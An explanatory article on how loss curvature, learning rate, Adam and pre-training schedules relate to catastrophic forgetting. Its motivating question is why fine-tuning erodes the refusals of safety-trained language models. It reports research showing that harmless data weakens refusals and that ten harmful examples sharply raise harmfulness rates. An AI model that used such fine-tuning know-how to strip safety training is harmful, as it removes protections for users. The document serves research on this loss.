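# Sharpness dynamics in fine-tuning and the loss of safety training

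## How safety training is lost, and how sharpness and step size interact

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In a later stage, called safety training, its developer teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to answer honestly. Companies, researchers and private users often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, so that it can handle their documents or their kind of question. A well-documented side effect is that the fine-tuned model tends to refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

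Researchers disagree about how safety training is lost. Some proposed explanations start from the shape of the loss, the quantity that training lowers by adjusting a model's weights in small steps. The curvature of the loss limits how large those steps can be. Theorists and experimenters have learned a good deal about how curvature and step size affect each other in neural networks. But most of that work concerns small image classifiers or models simple enough to solve on paper, and none of the curvature studies described below tested whether a model refuses requests.

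### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are now only of historical interest. The experiments used three ordinary datasets. Both models were trained on Alpaca and Dolly, which consist of everyday instructions with helpful answers, but only Llama-2 was trained on LLaVA-Instruct, which consists of instructions about images. Each run made a single pass through the data. The Llama-2 runs followed the official settings, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 128 examples per step, and updated all the weights.

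The safety test consisted of 330 harmful instructions written for the study, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the harmfulness rate is the share of instructions whose answer scored 5. Many later studies instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers rather than refuses. The harmfulness rate is stricter, since answers that score 3 or 4 don't count towards it.

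| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting values differ within a model because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Each prompt stayed the same before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning caused the rise within each row.

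Harmful data did far more damage. Ten openly harmful examples, shown five times each, took GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8% and Llama-2 to 50.0%. After harmless fine-tuning, most harmful requests still did not get the worst kind of answer. Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning got through more often than others, for both models and all the datasets. With 500 safety examples added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo ended at 19.7% instead of 31.8%, still well above its starting point, and adding 1,000 did no better.

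In a side experiment, Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate for Llama-2 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and cut the batch to 64, 32 or 16 examples, and refusals generally declined more. Training for more epochs did not reliably worsen the decline. They guessed that "larger and unstable gradient updates" might be pushing the model further from its safety training, but they did not measure curvature, so "unstable" was a conjecture. They offered two possible causes for the loss of refusals in general: catastrophic forgetting, meaning a large loss of earlier behaviour through training on something new, and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless.

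### Loss, gradient and sharpness

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the kind that Qi and colleagues used, each example pairs a prompt with a wanted response. Training looks for a change Δθ to the starting weights θ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ is the system prompt, uᵢ the user's message, aᵢ the desired response, and p the probability the model assigns to that response. If the dataset is harmless, the sum includes no harmful requests, so the loss can fall steadily while the model's answers to such requests change in any direction.

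The gradient ∇L is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, η, and subtracts the result from the weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch instead, which takes less computation per step but makes the gradient noisier. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning often used to save memory, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. The ideas below also apply to LoRA, with slopes and curvatures computed only with respect to the added matrices.

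The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the slopes change as the weights move. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. It depends on the loss as well as the weights, so the loss on a fine-tuning dataset and a loss that scored the refusal of harmful requests would have different sharpness at the same weights.

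### Why the learning rate has a limit

Take a model with a single weight x and the loss L = ½hx², a parabola with its lowest point at zero. Its curvature is h everywhere, and its gradient is hx. One step of gradient descent gives

x_new = x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

so every step multiplies x by the same factor, 1 − ηh. Suppose h = 100 and training starts at x = 1.

With η = 0.01 the factor is zero, and the first step lands exactly on the minimum. With η = 0.019 the factor is −0.9, so each step overshoots the minimum by less than the one before, and x is about 0.35 after ten steps. With η = 0.021 the factor is −1.1, so the overshoot grows with each step, and x is about 2.6 after ten steps and about 117 after fifty. The boundary between convergence and divergence is where the factor equals −1, which is at η = 2/h, here 0.02. Equivalently, for a given learning rate η, the steps diverge if the curvature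 exceeds 2/η.

With many weights, the same argument applies to each direction separately, because gradient descent on a quadratic loss acts independently along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The run therefore diverges if even one direction has curvature above 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic whose two curvatures are 20 and 1, so η must stay below 2/20 = 0.1. Both directions converge at η = 0.09, but at η = 0.11 the steep one diverges while the shallow one still converges.

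Near any given point, a neural network's loss is approximately quadratic, with curvatures given by the Hessian at that point. In classical optimization theory, if the sharpness never exceeds some value ℓ, each gradient descent step with step size η is guaranteed to lower the loss by at least η(2 − ηℓ)/2 times the squared length of the gradient. This guaranteed decrease is greatest at η = 1/ℓ and falls to zero at η = 2/ℓ. The textbook advice was therefore to determine the sharpness and keep the step size below 2/ℓ. This advice assumes that the sharpness stays constant, but in neural networks it usually changes during training.

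### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness. One run used a small network with two hidden layers, 5,000 images and a learning rate so low that the sharpness never reached the limit. After a brief initial dip, the sharpness rose for the rest of training, a tendency they named progressive sharpening. For one standard image network, with infinitely small steps, the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

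At practical learning rates, the sharpness rises until it reaches the limit of 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01. Once the sharpness passed this limit, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as the parabola predicts. The swings were too small to show in the loss for about 200 steps, and then the loss spiked. On a true quadratic the loss would have kept growing, but the network recovered and its loss went on falling unevenly over the longer run. From then on, the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η. This regime is called the edge of stability, and the team found it at every reasonable learning rate for standard networks on a standard image dataset.

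Two qualifications apply to language models. First, they train with cross-entropy, the negative log-probability in the formula above. Under that loss, sharpness typically drops again late in training, because cross-entropy has little curvature where the model is already confident and correct. Second, they train on small batches. Under SGD, sharpness does not settle at a fixed value as it does with full batches. Large learning rates and small batches keep it lower, so the 2/η rule describes only a tendency.

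### What prevents divergence

The parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so it can explain why the swings start but not why they stop. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2023) explains why they stop using the third-order term of the approximation, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place.

Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction, and let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Two constants describe the neighbourhood. The first, α, measures how strongly an ordinary downhill step raises the sharpness; it is the negative inner product of the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the sharpness. The second, β, is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. To a good approximation, each step then changes x and y as follows:

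x_new ≈ −(1 + ηy) x

y_new ≈ y + η(α − ½βx²)

While x is small, the second line reduces to progressive sharpening, with the sharpness growing by ηα per step. When y becomes positive, the factor in the first line exceeds 1 in size and the swings grow. The swings alternate in sign, so their direct effects largely cancel, but their effect on the sharpness accumulates because it depends on x², which is positive whatever the sign of x. Once the size of x exceeds √(2α/β), this effect outweighs the steady growth and the sharpness falls. It keeps falling until y is negative, the swings die down, and the cycle can begin again. Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilization. They showed that its long-run effect is close to that of gradient descent constrained to keep the sharpness at or below 2/η.

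The learning rate thus sets the speed of training and, at the edge of stability, also keeps training out of regions of the weight space that are too sharp for that rate. Two runs on the same data with different learning rates can therefore end at different weights.

The theory assumes that α is positive, so it explains what halts progressive sharpening but not what causes it. It also assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time. In *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the set of stable points the theory relies on is disconnected in some very simple networks. They then construct a small two-layer network with two inputs and one clipped weight, in which the stable set is well behaved, and prove that both progressive sharpening and self-stabilization occur there.

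### Why sharpness rises

That small network also gives perhaps the clearest picture of how sharpening can arise. One of its inputs is large but useless, like the background colour of a photograph, and the other is small but fully determines the right answer. The network multiplies each input by its own weight and then multiplies both by a shared weight, a. To fit the useful input, training has to increase a. The sharpness stays within 12% of a² times the variance of the useless input, so learning the useful input also steepens the loss in the direction of the useless one, where the oscillations later appear.

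Other results from the same kind of simplified model agree that sharpness grows with the weights. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) derives the curvatures of linear networks, which lack the usual nonlinear functions between layers. For two layers and suitably standardized inputs, the sharpness near the end of training is the sum of the squared norms of the two weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A related sum tracks the total size of the weights, which shrinks early in training while the outputs align with the labels, then grows. This would explain both the early dip and the later rise in sharpness.

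The data matter as well, though here the findings conflict. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, studied a linear network with one neuron per layer and found that a single property of the dataset largely sets how far the sharpness rises. They call it dataset difficulty:

Q = Σᵢ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

Here σᵢ is the strength of the i-th independent pattern in the inputs, and dᵢ is how much of the labels depends on that pattern. A dataset is difficult when the labels depend on patterns that are weak in the inputs, because the weights then have to change a lot. For two balanced layers, the main part of the final sharpness grows with the square root of Q. Q rises with the number of examples. It also predicted how much larger, nonlinear networks sharpened. In experiments by Yoo and colleagues, networks also sharpened more when they were deeper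 or trained with bigger batches. If the same held for language models, a small and easy fine-tuning set would cause little sharpening.

Singh and colleagues reach different results on two of these points. In their model, the sharpness of the solution does not depend on dataset size, and it is highest when one class of examples dominates, which makes the task easier. They acknowledge that both results disagree with the experiments of Cohen and colleagues. Their prediction about dominant classes also fails when they use raw image data instead of standardized inputs. It seems safer to rely on the experimental pattern, in which sharpness increases more with larger and harder datasets.

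Two further mechanisms that raise sharpness appear in solvable models. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that sharpness rises past 2/η in a tiny nonlinear classifier with the logistic loss, a two-class relative of cross-entropy. Sharpness rises because the classifier's margins, the distances by which it gets examples right or wrong, move towards zero, where the logistic loss curves most. This is the reverse of the late drop in sharpness under cross-entropy. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) shows that if the random error in the labels is stronger in some directions than in others, SGD drifts towards sharper solutions even at vanishingly small learning rates. This drift is unrelated to the 2/η limit and disappears when full-batch gradient descent replaces SGD.

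Sharpening is not universal either. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image models with ten optimizers and a dense range of learning rates. After adjusting for each optimizer's overall gain, they found that the sharpness curves nearly coincided below the edge. The model and data determined the shape of the curve, and the optimizer mattered only close to the edge. Sharpening appeared only above a certain learning rate, and at the lowest rates, sharpness was below its starting value after 200,000 steps.

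As of 2026, there are proofs of progressive sharpening for simple networks but no general explanation. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) ties the condition that α be positive to feature learning, the process by which a network changes its internal representations, but this condition mostly restates that sharpness rises rather than explaining why. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a broad survey of the field, lists the cause of progressive sharpening as an open problem and notes that no quantitative explanation exists for realistic nonlinear networks. To find out whether a given language model sharpens during fine-tuning, one has to measure its sharpness.

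### The catapult

During progressive sharpening, sharpness rises toward the limit from below, but fine-tuning can also begin with sharpness above the limit. The starting weights come from earlier training on other data, perhaps at another learning rate, so the new loss may be too sharp at those weights for the new learning rate. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) works out what happens in that case. Its simplest model, reduced to two weights, has the output f = uv and the loss L = ½(uv)², so training should bring uv to zero.

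The slope of the loss is fv in the direction of u and fu in the direction of v. One step of gradient descent therefore gives u − ηfv and v − ηfu. Now let λ = u² + v², which serves as the measure of curvature. (Strictly, λ is the eigenvalue of a related matrix, the neural tangent kernel. It is close to the sharpness and equals it when f = 0.) Multiplying the two new weights gives the new output, and adding their squares gives the new curvature:

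f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²) f

λ_new = λ + ηf²(ηλ − 4)

These equations are exact. When f is small, the first reduces to the parabola's rule with λ in place of h, so f grows if η exceeds 2/λ. The second equation describes how the curvature changes, which it could not do on the parabola. As long as η is below 4/λ, the bracket is negative and every step lowers the curvature, by an amount that grows with f².

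Start from u = 2, v = 0.1 and η = 0.6. Then f = 0.2 and λ = 4.01. The two thresholds are 2/λ ≈ 0.50 and 4/λ ≈ 1.00, and the learning rate lies between them. The first step takes f to about −0.28 and λ to about 3.97. Repeating the calculation gives the following course:

| Step | Output f | Loss ½f² | Curvature λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 4.01 |
| 1 | −0.28 | 0.039 | 3.97 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.071 | 3.90 |
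| 3 | −0.49 | 0.118 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.161 | 3.51 |
| 5 | −0.56 | 0.157 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.094 | 2.74 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 2.36 |

The loss grows eightfold in four steps. The growing output lowers the curvature λ faster and faster until λ is below 2/η ≈ 3.33, and the loss then falls quickly. Training ends at a minimum with a curvature of 2.36, whereas a run from the same start with a smaller step size would have ended near 4. This is called a catapult. The step size is too large for the local sharpness, so the loss rises temporarily before training settles in a flatter region.

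At learning rates below 2/λ, no catapult occurs and the curvature hardly changes. Above 4/λ, the bracket is positive, the curvature grows along with the output, and the model diverges. The 2/λ threshold is general, but the 4/λ threshold is specific to this simple model. For networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear function, Lewkowycz and colleagues found divergence only above roughly 12/λ, so real networks can recover from a larger overshoot than the two-weight model suggests. They saw the catapult in several kinds of image network trained with squared error, usually within the first hundred steps, and learning rates in the catapult range often gave the best test accuracy.

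Those networks started from random weights, so unlike a safety-trained model, they had no earlier training to lose. Catapult and self-stabilization both move the weights to a flatter region of the loss being trained on, but neither mechanism protects what the model learned before. The brief rise in loss might mark a large, abrupt change in the weights that erases earlier behaviour, or the flatter region could equally help preserve it. The two equations don't determine which will happen.

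### Adam, and what happens when the learning rate falls

The usual optimizer for fine-tuning language models is Adam or its close variant AdamW, which Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2. Hardly anyone uses plain gradient descent. Adam differs from it in two ways. First, Adam steps along a running average of recent gradients (momentum), and the parameter β₁, usually 0.9, sets how much of the past the average keeps. Second, it divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient (preconditioning), so that weights with small gradients still move.

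Both changes move the limit. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, froze the division at one moment of training and computed when the resulting method becomes unstable. The threshold is

(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

which is 3.8/(0.1η) = 38/η at the usual momentum of 0.9. Momentum alone thus raises the limit by a factor of 19, which *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers as one possible reason why Adam is so forgiving in practice. The threshold applies to the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam's rescaling. In full-batch training with real Adam, across several image networks, that quantity rose to 38/η and stayed there. AdamW behaved in the same way, and similar effects appeared with small batches, more strongly as the batches grew.

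The limit is 1.9 million at the learning rate Qi and colleagues took from the official recipe, 2 × 10⁻⁵, and 760,000 at their more aggressive 5 × 10⁻⁵. Comparing these figures with the image classifier's 200 is not very informative, because the gradient of a single weight in a large network is tiny, and dividing by it inflates the preconditioned sharpness. Judging whether a run is near its limit requires measuring the sharpness as well as knowing the learning rate.

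Adam also weakens the link between the edge of stability and flatness. Plain gradient descent can return to stability only if the weights move somewhere flatter, but Adam can also return by shrinking its steps. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, describe this as a feedback loop. When the steps overshoot, the gradients grow and Adam divides by larger numbers. This shrinks the steps and lowers the preconditioned curvature, even though the loss itself has not become flatter. When the steps are too small, the gradients shrink and the reverse happens. They proved this for quadratic losses, and for general losses without momentum. In experiments on networks up to GPT-2 medium, an early language model, they found that Adam holds the preconditioned curvature along the gradient direction at the threshold. The preconditioned sharpness itself can be well above its nominal limit,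 because the gradient may have almost no component in the direction of highest curvature.

In the 2022 experiments, ordinary sharpness kept rising after Adam reached its edge of stability, especially at small learning rates. A model trained with Adam can be at the edge of stability and still be in a very sharp region, so we can't assume that evidence about flatness from plain gradient descent applies to Adam.

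Most fine-tuning runs also lower the learning rate as they go, often nearly to zero. Since the limit is a constant divided by η, it rises as η falls. A cut from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit for plain gradient descent from 200 to 2,000. In a 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues tested a smaller cut. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness had settled at 200, and after 6,000 steps they cut η to 2/300. The sharpness began to climb at once and levelled off only at the new limit of 300, which shows that the higher learning rate had been holding it down.

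A decaying learning rate therefore allows sharpness to rise but does not force it to. In the equations of Damian and colleagues, sharpness grows by ηα per step, so decay raises the limit on sharpness but also slows its growth. If the learning rate decays quickly, training may end long before sharpness reaches the limit. Under cross-entropy, the late drop in curvature also counteracts this growth. Which effect dominates depends on how much training remains after the learning rate has fallen.

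### From curvature to refusals

The side experiment of Qi and colleagues is only suggestive. In their runs, a higher learning rate, which lowers the limit on sharpness, and a smaller batch, which adds noise, were both associated with weaker refusals. But a higher learning rate also moves the weights further at each step, and a batch size of 16 instead of 128 requires eight times as many steps per pass through the data. Either effect could move the model further from its safety training without any instability.

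Slow sharpening can't easily explain their attack with ten harmful examples, which raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50% in only five gradient steps. Five steps are too few for sharpness to rise gradually to a limit. A catapult could start that fast, as the two-weight model shows, but so could ordinary learning from ten examples of obeying harmful requests. The attack doesn't show what happens over the longer runs on harmless data.

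The theory also has a gap, because the limit of 2/η and its counterpart for Adam concern the loss on the fine-tuning data, while refusals depend on how the model answers prompts that this loss doesn't cover. Sharpness could explain the loss of refusals only if it reached these limits during fine-tuning, and if the resulting instability, or the flattening that follows it, disturbed the weights behind refusals more than ordinary training over the same distance does. The first condition may not hold. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites evidence that language models behave almost linearly in their weights during fine-tuning, and a model that is exactly linear in its weights and trained on squared error has a fixed curvature, so it can neither sharpen nor catapult. Are both conditions met when a safety-trained model learns from harmless data, or do its refusals weaken for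 reasons that have little to do with curvature?

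## The view that a sharp starting model and a large learning rate cause forgetting

One possible explanation of forgetting is that fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the change damages earlier learning more if it is large or if the loss on the earlier training data curves steeply in its direction. The size of the change depends strongly on the fine-tuning learning rate. The curvature comes largely from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. On this view, a model can forget a great deal without reaching the edge of stability or going through a catapult during fine-tuning, so evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear doesn't count against this explanation.

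Most of the evidence for this view comes from studies from 2025 and 2026 and concerns general abilities, such as answering science questions or predicting web text. Fine-tuning in these studies usually starts from a base model, which has had pre-training but no safety training.

### Longer pre-training, worse fine-tuned models

The main reason to suspect the starting model is catastrophic overtraining, in which pre-training a model beyond a certain point makes it worse after later modification. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found this in OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights, by fine-tuning copies saved at different points of its pre-training. The base model kept improving with more text. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens (words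 or parts of words) scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the copy pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. It was roughly level with a copy that had half as much pre-training.

The team tuned the learning rate separately for each copy, so one badly chosen rate can't explain the gap. But the effect is modest, and it did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

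The saved copies came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so the later copies had both seen more text and reached a lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer the pre-training, the more the noise damaged the model's predictions of web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code or question answering showed the same trend, and larger rates did more damage. They call this trend progressive sensitivity. Overtraining sets in when the sensitivity grows faster than the base model improves.

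They also proved a version of this for a two-layer linear network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the pre-training loss by σ². But noise of variance γ² in the weights now has one more pattern to disturb, which costs an extra 2dγ²σ in a network with d inputs. Learning the pattern therefore changes the loss of the noisy network by about

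σ(2dγ² − σ)

This is negative while the new patterns are strong and becomes positive once σ falls below 2dγ². After that, each new pattern improves the base model but worsens the noisy one. With more noise, the change happens earlier.

### Forgetting as distance times curvature

A short calculation connects this sensitivity to the Hessian. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use it to motivate their experiments. Let L be the pre-training loss, θ the weights of the base model and Δ the total change that fine-tuning makes to them. Approximating L near θ up to second order gives

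L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian of the pre-training loss at θ. Long pre-training leaves the gradient ∇L(θ) close to zero, so the middle term drops out. What remains is the rise in pre-training loss, which serves as the measure of forgetting:

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖²κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights have moved, and κ is the curvature of the pre-training loss in the direction of the move. If the weights move a distance of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100, the loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5. With a curvature of 20, it rises by only 0.1. If the curvature stayed at 100, the distance would have to shrink to about 0.045 to limit the rise to 0.1.

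The curvature κ can't exceed the sharpness, but it can be far lower. For a random direction, κ is on average the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) divided by the number of weights. A model can therefore be very sharp in a few directions and still tolerate a particular fine-tuning run.

The formula holds only when the gradient is negligible and the change is small enough for the quadratic approximation. Watts and colleagues checked it on models with 60 million weights, fine-tuned on computer code, and found that it usually overestimated forgetting. Its estimates were close at low fine-tuning learning rates and less accurate at higher ones, and also after longer pre-training. The formula therefore gives a rough upper limit on forgetting, but it is least accurate at the high learning rates that cause the most.

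### Why large fine-tuning steps forget more

A higher learning rate usually lets a model learn more from the new data in the same number of steps, so it might forget more simply because it has learned more. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, controlled for this by comparing models at equal fine-tuning loss. They took four base models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates. After a brief warmup, they held the rate constant so that a schedule would not affect the comparison. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense.

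All the models lost some accuracy, but at the same training loss, those with higher learning rates had lost more. A lack of room for both old and new knowledge can't easily explain this difference, because the same model fits the same data equally well at both rates. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, most of the forgetting happened early, and accuracy then stayed roughly level.

Rofin and colleagues also measured feature drift, the change in a model's internal representations relative to the starting model. For both the starting and fine-tuned models, they found the subspace spanned by the few directions in which activations at a given layer varied most. They then averaged the principal angles between the two subspaces, which describe how far one has rotated away from the other and are zero for identical models. At equal training loss, the average angle was larger for higher learning rates. In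 Gemma 3, it agreed almost perfectly with a second measure, based on a tool that splits activations into separate features.

Most of the difference between learning rates arose early in fine-tuning, so the team examined the first 100 steps. For each step, they evaluated the model at points along the line from the old weights to the new ones. Feature drift grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the line, while the loss fell quickly at first and then flattened out. Doubling the length of a step therefore roughly doubled the drift but reduced the loss by less than twice as much.

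The formula for a parabola shows how curvature enters. If the fine-tuning loss has slope g and curvature h along the step, a step of size s lowers it by gs − ½hs². If the drift is cs for some constant c, then

drift per unit of loss gained = c / (g − ½hs)

Step size and curvature appear only as the product hs, so doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the step size. In an experiment that supports this, Rofin and colleagues used the same learning rate to fine-tune copies of OLMo taken from different points in pre-training. The later copies, which were sharper, behaved as if they had a higher learning rate. Their drift also rose faster with step size, which this simple formula does not account for.

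An argument about single steps can't be the whole explanation, since two half steps along a straight line end at the same point as one full step. The explanation also needs a second direction. For example, suppose a loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, and both coordinates start at 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, each step multiplies the steep coordinate by 0.9. At 0.019, each step multiplies it by −0.9, so it switches sign but shrinks just as fast. After ten steps, the steep coordinate is 0.35 in both runs, and the losses are nearly equal, at 6.6 and 6.4. But the shallow coordinate has fallen to 0.99 in the slow run and 0.83 in the fast one, so it has moved about 17 times as far in the fast run. If earlier abilities depend on the shallow coordinate, the fast run forgets more at almost the same loss.

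Rofin and colleagues discount distance as an explanation because all their runs reached the same loss. In the example, very different distances give the same loss, so their result could come from longer moves as well as from moves in worse directions.

They reproduced the effect in a diagonal linear network, a toy model in which each of 100 effective weights is the product of two trainable numbers. Pre-training had used features 23 to 66, and the fine-tuning task needed features 0 to 45. There were fewer training examples than weights, so many solutions fitted the new data perfectly, with or without the old features. With a small learning rate, the network found a solution close to its starting point and kept most of features 46 to 66, which only pre-training had used, while a large learning rate mostly erased them. In two other runs with the same learning rate but different initial sharpness,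 measured as the trace of the Hessian, the network that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more.

### Pre-training schedules and sharpness

If sharpness makes a base model fragile, learning rate decay may contribute to that fragility. Developers usually lower the learning rate η during pre-training, which raises the sharpness limit of 2/η and may let the model become sharper. A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually along a cosine curve. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the drop from the effect of training on more text.

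Calculating Hessian eigenvalues takes too much computing power for models with billions of weights, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute. They added tiny random noise to all the weights and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For small noise, this change depends on the total curvature over all directions, not just the largest eigenvalue. In a model with 14 million weights, small enough for them to compute both, the substitute closely followed the true sharpness throughout pre-training.

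By this measure, sharpness rose during the pre-training of all five models that Rofin and colleagues examined. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had used warmup-stable-decay schedules. Their sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and climbed steeply once it began to fall. The researchers then fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pre-training for 500 steps each. In SmolLM3, forgetting and feature drift increased sharply only once the pre-training learning rate began to decay, although the amount of text had grown throughout pre-training. They conclude that learning rate decay, and not the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining.

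A direct test did not confirm this. The team resumed pre-training SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. The sharpness curves were similar, and sharpness even seemed to decline slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different pre-training dataset distorted the result. They accept that their evidence on this link is only correlational.

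Better causal evidence comes from models that differ only in their learning rate schedule. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pre-trained models with one and eight billion weights, some with a decaying learning rate and some with a constant one. In the smaller models, decay made the trace of the Hessian two to three times as large on both the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data. The increase on the fine-tuning data matters because the argument about step size concerns the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

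Models pretrained without learning-rate decay predicted text less well before fine-tuning but did slightly better afterwards. Their average score on tests of instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness was 0.3 points above that of the best decayed model at one billion weights, and 1.1 points above it at eight billion. Across the schedules at one billion weights, models with a larger trace tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71, from only a handful of models). Yano and colleagues also searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. At one billion weights, the best rate for the model without decay was three times that for all the others, which fits the idea that flatter models tolerate larger steps.

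Some evidence comes from quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory and so disturbs them without fine-tuning them on a new task. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that larger learning rates in pre-training lead to smaller errors after rounding.

But decay can't be the whole cause of overtraining. In the controlled runs of Springer and colleagues, every model ended at a learning rate of zero, yet sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. This control is imperfect, because a longer cosine run also spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to rise.

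### Making the base model flatter on purpose

Watts and colleagues tested the view most directly, by varying how flat the loss was around the base model and measuring how much the model forgot. They pre-trained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens, in more than 80 runs. One set of models used AdamW alone, and the other added sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This lowers the loss at the worst nearby point and so favours flat regions, but it takes about twice as much compute per step.

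They fine-tuned the models on five datasets at a wide range of learning rates. They measured forgetting as the rise in pre-training loss and, for each base model, found the least forgetting at a given fine-tuning loss.

The best-known result compares the AdamW and SAM models with 60 million weights after 192 billion tokens of pre-training. When both had learned StarCoder, a collection of computer code, equally well, the pre-training loss had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model, or 80% less. SAM's advantage on StarCoder grew with longer pre-training. SAM helped least on Tülu 3, probably because its text resembles the pre-training data.

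Watts and colleagues found that models trained with SAM forgot less than those trained with AdamW, even when the base models had equal pre-training loss. This suggests that SAM did not merely slow training down and stop short of the fragile stage, although it often left the base model slightly worse. The comparison also favoured AdamW, since they had tuned the learning rates for AdamW and reused them for SAM.

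Changing only the learning rate also reduced forgetting. A rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ gave the best base model, but forgetting kept falling as the rate rose to 3 × 10⁻³, the highest that Watts and colleagues tried. With warmup-stable-decay schedules, decaying the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but the shortest decay, over the last 5%, led to the least forgetting. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, a direct comparison found less forgetting with warmup-stable-decay than with cosine schedules.

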